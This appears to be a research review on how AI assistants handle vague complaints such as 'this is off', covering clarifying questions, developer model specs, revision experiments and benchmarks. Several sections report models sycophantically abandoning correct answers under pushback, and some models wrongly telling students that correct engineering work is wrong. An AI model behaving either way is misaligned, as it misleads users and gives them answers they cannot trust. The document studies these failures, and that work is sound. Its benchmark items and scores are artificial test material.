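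According to Anthropic, an assistant that asks more often on harder tasks seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty. The company also warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before changing anything, could also have affected the numbers. Tests in which the researchers know what each user wants are better for judging whether a question was needed.

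The figures also don't show how Claude Code responds to criticism, because they combine questions about a first request with questions that followed a complaint. Task complexity isn't a good substitute for that distinction, since a complaint about a very simple task, such as "This is off" about a four-sentence email, can be impossible to interpret.

The figures help in judging how much time a wrong guess might waste. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user would usually have noticed a misreading quickly. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. If Claude Code misunderstands a complaint at the start of such a turn, the user may wait most of an hour for the wrong result, so a short question beforehand would be well worth asking.

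In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by assistants that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, the same kind of action for which the earlier calculation gave a threshold of 97% confidence. Because such actions are rare, an assistant could require that much confidence before taking them without asking many more questions overall.

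All of these figures are for Anthropic's models, and the Claude Code data are almost entirely about software. The figures also predate the current models, which may ask clarifying questions more often or less often.

### What developers tell their models to do

How often an assistant asks depends partly on its training. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe in general terms when their models should ask.

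OpenAI's advice on asking clarifying questions has changed gradually. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults in the first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, which included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". By February 2025, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by Mowshowitz, this had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The newer wording allows the assistant to act on a guess if it states what it has assumed. It was also only a guideline, the kind of rule in the document that the user's wishes and the circumstances can most easily override.

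OpenAI (2025) was more specific about assistants that take actions. It described a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that responds by deleting all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI said, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This is close to an informal version of the value of information.

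The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as follow their instructions, and lists "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The new version also drops most of the detailed rules on style. Models should instead adapt more to each user's preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

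When a user complains about an email the assistant drafted, it seems better for the assistant to look for evidence of the problem before asking about it. If it remembers that the user always writes formally to this client, it can reasonably suspect that the cheerful greeting was the problem. Memory can also mislead it, for example if the user once asked for a formal tone only because the news was bad. The assistant could guard against this by stating what it has inferred, so the user can correct it.

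In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, so the advice on asking clarifying questions has probably not changed much. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A complaint that gives no details is often a difficult case.

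Anthropic's constitution similarly advises asking in cases of genuine ambiguity, but its example of an essay that should flow better focuses more on how much to change.

Both companies also have rules for criticism that may be mistaken. The February 2025 Model Spec told the assistant not to be sycophantic and gave that rule more weight than its rule about asking questions. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That would apply to a user who insists that the 14th is a Thursday when it isn't. The equivalent in Anthropic's constitution is the earlier bug example, in which Claude objects and then complies.

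These rules are easier to apply to corrections than to bare complaints. A complaint like "This is off" contains no claim to check and no instruction the assistant could follow while stating its disagreement. The assistant first has to find out what the complaint is about, and the only guidance it has for that is the general advice on asking clarifying questions.

"Necessary", "appropriate" and "genuine" all leave the model to decide how unclear a message must be before it asks. It makes sense not to set a number, because the confidence needed to justify a guess ranged from 33% to 97% in the email example alone, and any single figure would often be a bad fit. But under this wording, one assistant could ask after almost every complaint and another after almost none, and both could arguably be following the rules.

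## How models revise after vague and specific criticism

An assistant that revises without asking can use only the information in the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much this affects revisions by planting faults in good answers and having models repair them with different amounts of help. The study provides unusually direct evidence on bare complaints because the feedback follows a finished answer and the researchers varied only its level of detail.

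### Planted faults and three levels of feedback

The researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, changing as little as possible. One version swapped a cause with its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number with a similar but wrong one, and one reversed a piece of logic, such as a "greater than" sign. People checked 64 of the faulty answers and agreed that 92% were wrong.

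Gemini also wrote three short replies to each faulty answer, in the style of someone typing in a hurry. If the answer swapped cause and effect, the vaguest reply might be "Nope", the next "That's backward" and the most specific "Other way around, X causes Y". A model then revised the answer after seeing one of these replies or none, with instructions to improve it either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had access to the correct fix, judged whether each revision had made it.

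| Feedback | Faults fixed by the large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Faults fixed by the small model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Compared with no feedback, a bare complaint raised the share of faults fixed by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Naming the problem raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and explaining the fix by 9 and 32. More specific feedback helped more throughout, although the paper's figures don't always match. In its text, the small model fixed 42.7% of faults unaided and 77.9% with full feedback, a gain of about 35 points rather than 32.

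The large model gained less because it found most of the faults by itself. Today's strongest models would probably find even more, so feedback would help them less on tasks like these.

Even "Nope" helped, perhaps because it prompted the models to look for a mistake. In the one exception, where the planted fault was a swapped cause and effect, the large model fixed 84.8% of answers unaided but only 79.6% after a bare complaint. The difference of about five answers in a hundred may be chance, but a model that knows only that something is wrong could also alter a correct part of the answer. Without feedback, the models tended to change tone and layout, and specific feedback shifted their revisions towards substance.

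The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations. The large model resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases without being shown it and in 89% when shown it. For the small model, the rates were 26% and 53%. These gains are less certain than the results on planted faults. Agreement between a person's verdicts and the model judge's had a kappa of 0.81 on the planted faults but only 0.24 on 63 real examples, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judge also had no planted fault to check for in the real conversations. It could check only whether the revision did what the user said, which favours a model that was shown the user's message. If the user said only "that's incorrect", the judge had no way to check whether the revision was right.

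### What a clarifying question could add

The gaps between the levels give a rough upper limit on how much a clarifying question can help. At best, a user who had only complained answers by explaining the fix, which moves the assistant from the second row of the table to the last. The gain is 5.9 percentage points for the large model and 21.3 for the small one. If the user can say only what the problem is, the gains are about 3 and 6 points.

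If, as in the email example, a wrong final answer counts as a loss of 1 and a question as a loss of 0.1, the large model should not ask after every complaint, because asking saves at most 0.059. The small model should ask every time if at least 47% of users can explain the fix. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 3, because someone has to undo an action, the large model should also ask every time once about 57% of users can explain the fix.

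The 5.9-point ceiling is an average over all complaints. After a bare complaint, the large model left about 10% of the faults in place. If it could recognise those cases and ask only then, it could get nearly all of that gain while asking about a tenth as many questions.

The ceiling probably doesn't apply to matters of taste. A model can find a reversed "greater than" sign by rereading the code, but it can't learn that a user dislikes cheerful greetings by rereading the email. In the earlier example, the assistant's best guess about the email was right half the time, so a full answer was worth 50 points rather than 6.

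The experiment offers limited evidence of this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted faults in answers to 250 creative-writing requests but left these cases out of their main results. Including them lowers the large model's unaided rate from 86.3% to 77.1% and slightly raises its rate with full feedback, to 96.9%. If all 250 requests count equally, the model unaided fixed only about 59% of the faults in creative writing, but with full feedback it fixed nearly all of them, a gain of about 41 points.

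The researchers had good reason to set these results aside, because in 13 of the 32 creative samples that people checked, the change hadn't made the answer wrong. But a user can dislike a story that contains no error, and a model that searches for an error will find nothing to fix. Even so, the planted faults concerned a story's content and logic more than its style, so they are only a partial substitute for complaints about taste. The real conversations don't cover these complaints, because the researchers filtered out feedback such as "I don't like your tone".

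### Whether user feedback is too noisy to use

Liu and colleagues had earlier reached a less hopeful conclusion. From each of two collections of chats, they took 1,000 requests that had led to negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini answered each request twice, once seeing only the request and once also seeing the original answer and the user's feedback. A reward model then compared the answers.

| Comparison | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
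|---|---|---|
| Answer from scratch beats the original | 81% | 89% |
| Answer using the feedback beats the original | 89% | 84% |
| Answer using the feedback beats the one from scratch | 48% | 44% |
| The same, with the feedback hidden from the reward model | 19% | 9% |

In the first three rows, the reward model could see the feedback when comparing answers. Answers that used the feedback and answers that ignored it both usually beat the original, which an older and weaker model had written, but using the feedback gave no advantage.

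Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the problem lies with the judges. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare revisions written with and without feedback, but didn't show it the feedback. For the large model's revisions of the planted faults, Gemini chose the version written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Yet the versions written with feedback had fixed more faults.

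A further analysis covered only cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the fault and the other revision had not, so a good judge should always have preferred the one with feedback. For planted faults, the judge preferred it in 54.6% of cases for the large model and about 81% for the small one. For real conversations, the figures were only 34% and 54%.

The judge could detect the faults in a simpler comparison, choosing the original answer over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time. In a revision, a small correction is easier to miss among many changes of wording and layout, and the judge seems to favour polish. Models are also worse at judging corrections to faults they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the corrected one in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the fault itself without feedback, but in 72.2% of cases where it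 had needed feedback.

This reply is convincing for planted faults, where it is clear which revision is right. It is weaker for real conversations, because the 34% figure depends on labels that mark which revision solved the problem, and those labels agreed poorly with a person's.

The bias also can't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results, since their feedback-informed answers did no better even when the reward model could see what the user had asked for. A difference in method may explain part of the gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised the same answer with and without feedback, while Liu and colleagues compared a revision with an answer written from scratch. A revision of a weak draft may keep the draft's other faults. Liu and colleagues also kept personal complaints that the later study removed.

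Specific feedback helps a model fix a particular fault, but that benefit may be lost if the model keeps a bad draft. If a user's answer to a clarifying question shows that the whole approach was wrong, the assistant should probably start again.

### Giving in to mistaken criticism

Every complaint about a planted fault was justified, but users also complain about correct answers. Early chat models handled such complaints badly. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models changed 46% of their answers when challenged with questions such as "Are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

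Later models change their answers less often when challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when given a false counter-claim. Gupta and colleagues also found that three small models were about 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to give an answer, right or wrong, when the user's objection named it. Specific criticism therefore helps more than vague criticism when it is right, but also does more harm when it is wrong.

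#### When a bare complaint does more harm than good

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared a bare complaint with one that included the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. The user then replied "I think that's wrong" to every answer, right or wrong. The model corrected 12 of its 81 wrong answers and abandoned 71 of its 119 right ones. When the user included the correct answer with the complaint, the model corrected 65 of the 81.

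When this model revises after a bare complaint, it repairs about 15% of its wrong answers and spoils about 60% of its right ones, so revising improves its answers overall only if more than 80% of complaints are justified. In the leaving speech example, 91% were justified. If the user had complained about 30% of good drafts, only 64% would have been justified, and the model would have done better to keep its answer.

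Asking a model to try again rarely helps when it doesn't know the fact. Tran took the 81 errors that remained after the model had answered twice and asked it again, started a new chat or let it decline to answer, but these methods almost never produced a correct answer. In a test with four models, a retrieved sentence containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of such errors, while a sentence without the answer corrected at most 12%. An assistant that can search should therefore look up a disputed fact before it asks the user. If it finds nothing, it could ask "What do you have instead?", though the user's answer may also need checking.

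#### Rechecking an answer

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows why counting changed answers isn't enough when a model can work out the problem. Huang and Zhang replayed the same conversations with and without a line of criticism for eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In a set of arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to criticism by redoing the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to at least 70% under four of the six polite forms of criticism tested. When it showed its working, it usually ended up with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

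Most of these models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so they might do better in normal use. Still, the contrast supports checking a disputed date before changing it, and keeping it if it is right. A clarifying question would only delay the check. A question is more useful if the complaint is just "this is off" and every fact checks out, because the remaining possible problems are mostly matters of taste.

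Huang and Zhang also tested moral judgments about short everyday scenarios, without treating any verdict as correct. Some models gave way mainly to an opposing opinion, and others mainly to a challenge that offered no alternative. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15. Researchers who test a model only with specific corrections therefore learn little about how it will respond to complaints that offer no alternative.

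Both kinds of criticism had a larger effect on scenarios where the model's own verdicts varied than on scenarios where its verdict was always the same, by nearly 40 points on average. Some of this is reasonable, since weak evidence should matter more to someone who is undecided. But when an assistant is undecided about an email's tone, the user's preference settles the matter, so asking for it makes more sense than switching to the opposite tone.

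#### Stubbornness as the price of resistance

Some recent models still tell people that correct work is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars used in many bridges. A simulated student presented a correct solution, insisted that it was wrong and said that friends, a professor and the textbook all disagreed with it. On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected the student's solution in 1.6% to 50% of cases.

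The student, not the model, wrote the work being criticized, so this is only an analogy for an assistant defending its own answer. The researchers also didn't test how often the models rejected correct work when the student asked neutrally. A good tutor would confirm that the solution is correct, because asking the student where the mistake is would reinforce the false belief that there is one.

Making models more resistant to pushback can also make them reject good corrections. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers to multiple-choice questions. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, such as a textbook or an expert,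 Opus 5's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98%. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to accept reliable corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same trade-off.

Shapira and colleagues doubt that the models were trying to please anyone, because the models gave in to a false claim about as often when they were told that the user would never see the answer. The researchers conclude that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. Training may instead have made agreement a habit that persists whether or not the user will see the answer. In either case, telling an assistant to stand firm isn't enough, because it also needs a way to tell good criticism from bad. It can check facts, and it can ask the user about things only the user knows.

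### Applying a complaint too widely

An assistant can also understand a complaint correctly but apply it where it doesn't belong, for example by extending a rule about emojis in emails to a boss to other messages. To address this, Stephan and colleagues generated some requests where the feedback should apply and others where it shouldn't, then trained the model to change its behaviour only on the first kind. This method depends on the user having said when the feedback applies.

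Within a single piece of work, an assistant is often right to apply feedback more widely than the user stated it. When a person broke one extra block, the Minecraft assistant correctly inferred that the other extra blocks were wrong too and removed them. A user who points out one misspelt name probably wants the assistant to correct it everywhere in the document.

The risk is greater when a developer applies one person's complaint to everyone, as with the vegan pasta recipe. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, answers that used the feedback did much worse when the reward model was given the original request without the feedback.

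Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on answers written by GPT-4o-mini. On a test of short, simple questions, training on answers that used feedback worked better than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons. On longer and more detailed requests, it worked worse in all four, and in one case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that such training may teach a model to look for unstated wishes when it should follow clear instructions. But the answers that used feedback may also have been worse for other reasons, such as building on a weak draft.

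An assistant with memory could make the same mistake with a single user. Suppose a user says that the greeting in an email about a late report is too cheerful, and the assistant is 70% sure that this applies to every email to that client. If the user would correct the first greeting that was too stiff, a wrong guess causes a loss of 0.15 only once. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, which is less than the loss of 0.1 from asking a question. The assistant should therefore proceed without asking and mention what it has remembered.

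But the user may never make that correction, because they don't connect a slightly stiff email with something they said weeks ago. If the wrong rule affects 20 emails and makes each one worse by 0.02, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.12, which would justify asking one question beforehand. None of the studies above tested an assistant that carries complaints from one conversation to the next, so they can't show how common this is. If the assistant doesn't ask, the narrower reading seems safer, since a user will notice having to repeat a complaint but may not notice a rule applied too broadly.

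## Testing whether models ask when they should

Most of the experiments on revision told a model to revise an answer or tested whether it would give in to pushback, so they show little about whether it would have asked a question on its own. Researchers have tested separately whether models ask questions, but nearly always in response to unclear first requests rather than to feedback.

### Three skills and four measures

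A model can fail at any of Zhang and Choi's three skills: deciding when to ask, choosing what to ask and using the answer. To test the third skill alone, they had GPT-3.5 write a good question and answer for each ambiguous input and gave both to other models. On factual questions, this raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%. When all readings of a question counted equally, however rare, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%, so a test that ignores how common each reading is will exaggerate the need for questions. When translating ambiguous sentences into French, all four Llama 2 models did worse with the answer than without it. Zhang and Choi attribute this to the models' weak French, and even a perfect question does not help a model that is too weak at the task to use the answer.

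Tests mainly use four measures. The first two are how often the model asks when the input is ambiguous and how often it asks when the input is clear. The third is the quality of the result after the user has answered any questions, and the fourth is that quality minus a penalty for each question.

Suppose a test contains 100 pieces of criticism, of which 20 are unclear. A correct draft scores 1, an incorrect one scores 0, and each question subtracts 0.1. Every model writes a correct draft when the criticism is clear or when it gets an answer to its question. When it guesses at unclear criticism, it is right half the time.

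| Model | Asks when unclear | Asks when clear | Quality after the answer | Quality minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Asks selectively | 80% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model that always asks scores highest on the first measure and on quality, although 80 of its 100 questions are pointless. When each question carries a penalty, this model does no better than one that never asks. If the penalty were below 0.025 per question, however, always asking would score higher than asking selectively.

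Real models behave like the top row. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models relying on prompting alone either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Instead of penalizing each question, a test can limit how many the model may ask. Zhang and Choi let a model ask about only 10% of inputs and measured how much its results improved. Their own method has the model simulate ten replies to its question for each input, then ask about the inputs where those replies differ most. At best, this improved results twice as much as choosing inputs at random.

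Counting questions is a poor measure of burden because a quick "Which client?" counts the same as a rambling paragraph. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a measure that adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. When people compared two conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. On customer-service tasks, limiting eight models to between one and three questions reduced the burden by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward, so many of the questions they asked without a limit evidently achieved little. Asking too many questions can also make models less successful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised success on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more reversed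 some of the gain.

### How often models ask

*Knowing but Not Showing*, the source of the earlier finding that models answer directly more than 95% of the time, also tested whether they notice ambiguity. It used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous in the way that "Who played Annie?" is, since there are several films. Ten models answered the questions normally. Separately, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. These are the results for five of them:

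| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The paper concludes that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. It is clearly right that they don't show it, but it overstates how well they recognize ambiguity, because most of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. If both kinds of question count equally, the ten models judged between 51% and 62% correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. Training GPT-4o to ask whenever it judges a question ambiguous would therefore produce many needless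 questions.

Giving the models relevant passages to read made them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking for clarification on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. A complaint also comes with plenty of text (the draft and the conversation), which might discourage questions in the same way.

Those models date from 2023 to 2025, but newer ones aren't obviously different. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on queries from users of a commercial assistant. Fewer than 11% of the underspecified queries led to a question. For their benchmark, the researchers removed details from complete requests, so that "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". They therefore know exactly what is missing, and they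 can use the complete versions to check whether models ask unnecessary questions.

A different test gives nearly the opposite impression. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on 500 advice requests that left out something crucial. The average was only 24.2%, and twelve older models scored under 10%, but GPT-5 with reasoning reached 81.4%, Grok 4 78.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 62.2%. These scores measure the quality of the replies, not how often the models asked questions. For example, a reply loses four of its ten points if its questions miss the most important gap.

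The choice of requests probably explains much of the contrast. GPT-4.1 wrote the requests for HumanAgencyBench and was instructed to make the missing information "extremely obvious". Recent models apparently do ask when the gap is that obvious. The test also has no complete requests, so a model that asked good questions about every request would get top marks.

Small changes in wording can also affect scores. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but almost any addition to the request lowered its score, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 with two standing instructions, one to support the user's autonomy and one to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. Scores for asking were 5 to 22 points higher with the first instruction. A developer can therefore shift the behaviour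 by adding a sentence, but only to a limited extent.

It is hard to say which result better predicts how assistants respond to complaints. A complaint like "This is off" obviously leaves out needed information, as the requests in HumanAgencyBench do. But the assistant also has a draft that it could change without asking.

### When the user's reply is unclear too

In most tests, the model asks only one question or the user is assumed to give a useful answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations in which the assistant has already asked about an ambiguous request and the user has replied in one of six ways. The model must then choose whether to answer or ask again. The percentages show how often three of the ten models chose correctly.

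| User's reply | Example or description | Right next step | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Supplies the missing detail | Answer | 36.8% | 48.7% | 96.6% |
| Vague | "Sort of, I guess." | Ask | 94.8% | 95.5% | 36.5% |
| Off the point | "Let's talk about something else." | Ask | 96.1% | 94.5% | 60.3% |
| Contradictory | "It's urgent. No rush actually." | Ask | 91.9% | 97.4% | 42.4% |
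| Factually wrong | "Paris is the capital of Germany." | Ask | 93.7% | 83.7% | 38.8% |
| Refusal | Declines to say more | Answer | 35.6% | 14.5% | 72.9% |

These figures seem to show two opposite habits, with Qwen mostly answering regardless of what the user says and Claude and Gemini mostly continuing to ask. Luo and colleagues instead conclude that models ask too little, especially as conversations get longer. A program that always asked again would be right for four of the six types, or 67% of the time, which is better than two of the ten models.

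The scoring may partly explain the decline in longer conversations. Llama 3.1 8B was right 53.4% of the time on the first turn and, averaged over the six types of reply, 71.2% on the second. Multiplying the two gives 38.0%, the score that the paper reports for this model's second turn in its breakdown by kind of ambiguity. The same calculation comes within a point of the reported score for each of the other nine models. In that breakdown, a model seems to have got credit for the second turn only if it had also been right on the first. Scores would then drop even if models chose equally well throughout.

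The "right" step is also sometimes debatable. A second question isn't always a mistake, because someone who asks for help with a report and then names its subject precisely may still need to say how long it should be. The results for users who wouldn't explain are more worrying, because Gemini asked them again about 85% of the time. Some people who write "this is off" will answer a question with "I don't know, just fix it", and they won't want another question.

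Luo and colleagues also built a system that first guesses which of the six types a person fits. It raised Qwen's score from 57.9% to 88.0%. But the type largely determines the right step in this test, so a system built around the six types in effect has part of the answer in advance. It may do less well with people who don't fit any of them.

### What models ask about

Asking at the right time helps little if the question is poor. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests models that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and the rest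 were unrelated to any requirement.

*ClarEval* evaluates the content of clarifying questions about code. It turns 750 programming problems into 2,250 unclear ones by removing the goal, removing technical constraints or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Its measures include the share of missing constraints that the model recovers and the average number of turns it needs to recover each one.

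GPT-5-Coder did best overall, recovering 95% of the constraints in about 1.5 turns each. Qwen2.5-Coder needed about 2.4. Skill at the first question was only weakly correlated (0.32) with skill in a longer exchange. ClarEval is meant to penalise silent assumptions, requests for "more details", redundant questions, and questions that raise one small point at a time. The turn count can't catch all of these by itself, because it covers only constraints that the model recovered. A model that asked about one easy constraint and ignored four others would get a perfect score for speed. ClarEval therefore also reports a combined measure of speed and completeness. Every task in ClarEval is unclear, as in HumanAgencyBench.

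People often don't ask a question when something is ambiguous, although benchmarks like these usually assume that ambiguity calls for one. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft building task in which one person can see the target structure and tells another where to put the blocks. The builders asked 182 clarification questions. The conversations also contained 40 ambiguous references, such as "the previous one", but Madge and colleagues found only one that had a clarification question even loosely related to it.

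When a reference was unclear, the builders usually guessed, placed a block and let the architect object. In one case a builder guessed wrong, the architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder corrected it and asked "like that?". A language model given the same instruction asked which of two positions the architect meant, which would have saved some work in this case. Still, guessing is sensible when a mistake is visible at once and takes seconds to undo, as the decision theory predicts.

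The builders kept their questions to the task itself, such as "Are we repeating the structure?" Such questions could spare both people several instructions, but models asked fewer of them. Madge and colleagues also found that reasoning led models to ask more questions, and more relevant ones, whereas the REVOIR researchers saw very few questions at most reasoning settings.

Most of these builders would fail a test that counted every ambiguous "this" as a reason to ask. The human approach to the email would be to tone down the greeting and ask "like that?", which is close to revising and stating the assumption.

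### Patient users and fixed labels

The users in these tests are mostly simulated, and they tend to be more helpful than real people. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, the ordinary simulated operator gave fuller corrections than people did, which changed the same model's results. On 22 tasks, 48.5% of the model's first plans were unworkable with the simulated operator, compared with 32.9% with people. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% with the simulated operator and 7.6% with people. An unrealistic user can therefore make a model look worse at one stage and better at the next.

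Simulated users can also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Models scored 0.14 on average when an answer contradicted the task and 0.29 otherwise, so some apparent failures to use an answer were due to the simulated user's errors. A simulated user can instead give away too much. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tried prompting models not to ask directly for the final answer, which a simulated user may well know but a real one wouldn't.

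The labels are the other weak point. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that a question isn't equally ambiguous for every model. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model that has information about only one of the films has no reason to ask which is meant. Most benchmarks would record this as a failure to ask, although the cause is a gap in the model's knowledge.

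*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) estimates ambiguity from the possible readings of a question rather than from a model's answers, because a model that lacks knowledge may give the same answer to two different readings. This method detected ambiguity slightly better than earlier ones that relied on answers (63.3 against 60.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect), so neither approach works very well yet.

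The two positions seem compatible. A complaint has the same possible meanings whoever reads it, but whether a question is worth asking depends on the reader. An assistant that remembers the user may understand "this is off" without help, and another may not. Zhang and Choi's approach handles this better than a fixed label because it counts a question as useful if the answer improves the result of the model being tested.

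### A test for unclear criticism

None of the tests above measures whether a model asks a question after a bare complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models bare complaints about finished answers, but told them to revise. ClarifyMT-Bench has vague users, but they are replying to a question. Tang and colleagues' planning test comes closest because its improved simulated operator often rejects a plan without saying why, but the test counts only questions asked before the first plan.

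A test could pair each finished draft with a criticism and a hidden description of what the user wants changed. The same email and the same comment, "this is off", would appear several times, but the user would object to the greeting in some cases and to the apology or the mention of a phone call in others, so no model could tell from the text alone which was meant. To match how often each fault occurs in real life, researchers could ask people to criticise the drafts first and explain what they meant afterwards. The drafts should contain matters of taste as well as errors, because a model can often find an error without help.

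The test also needs criticism that shouldn't prompt a question, and it needs both tasks where a mistake is easy to undo and tasks where it is hard to undo. The table uses the earlier penalties for the email, which are 0.1 for a question, 0.15 for a wrong draft that the user corrects, and 3 for a wrong email that has gone to the client.

| Criticism | The user reads the new draft first | The assistant sends the email at once |
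|---|---|---|
| "This is off", best guess 50% likely | Revise (expected loss from guessing 0.075) | Ask (1.5) |
| "This is off", after the user has mentioned that the client is angry, best guess 90% likely | Revise (0.015) | Ask (0.3) |
| "Make the greeting more sober" | Make the change | Make the change and send |
| "The 14th is a Thursday", when it is a Friday | Check, keep the date and explain | Check, explain and wait before sending |

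These are predictions, so the test shouldn't use them as labels. Instead, each model would respond to every bare complaint twice, once told to revise immediately and once told to ask first. The difference in results would show how asking affected that model's work, and a third run without either instruction would show whether the model makes the better choice on its own. Comparing conversations that happened to include a question with those that didn't would be misleading. In PersonaCUABench, models asked more often on harder tasks, which makes questions look less useful than they are.

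One more run would tell the model the intent at the start, to show whether its failures come from poor questions or poor revising. Tang and colleagues did this with their planning tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss on its first plan, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 when it had to ask for the facts and 0.03 when it received them all in advance, so nearly all its difficulty was in finding out the facts.

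The simulated users should vary. Some would name the fault when asked, while others would recognise it only when the assistant suggested it, say "just fix it", accept whichever option the assistant offered, or leave after a second bad draft. Tang and colleagues' improved simulated operator is a good model for this. Ordinary code first chooses the operator's reaction, matching the rates they observed in people, and a language model then only picks out the relevant facts and writes the reply. This operator left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans, close to the 43% for people. Real people should still take part in some of the conversations, which would also show how often users can explain a bare complaint.

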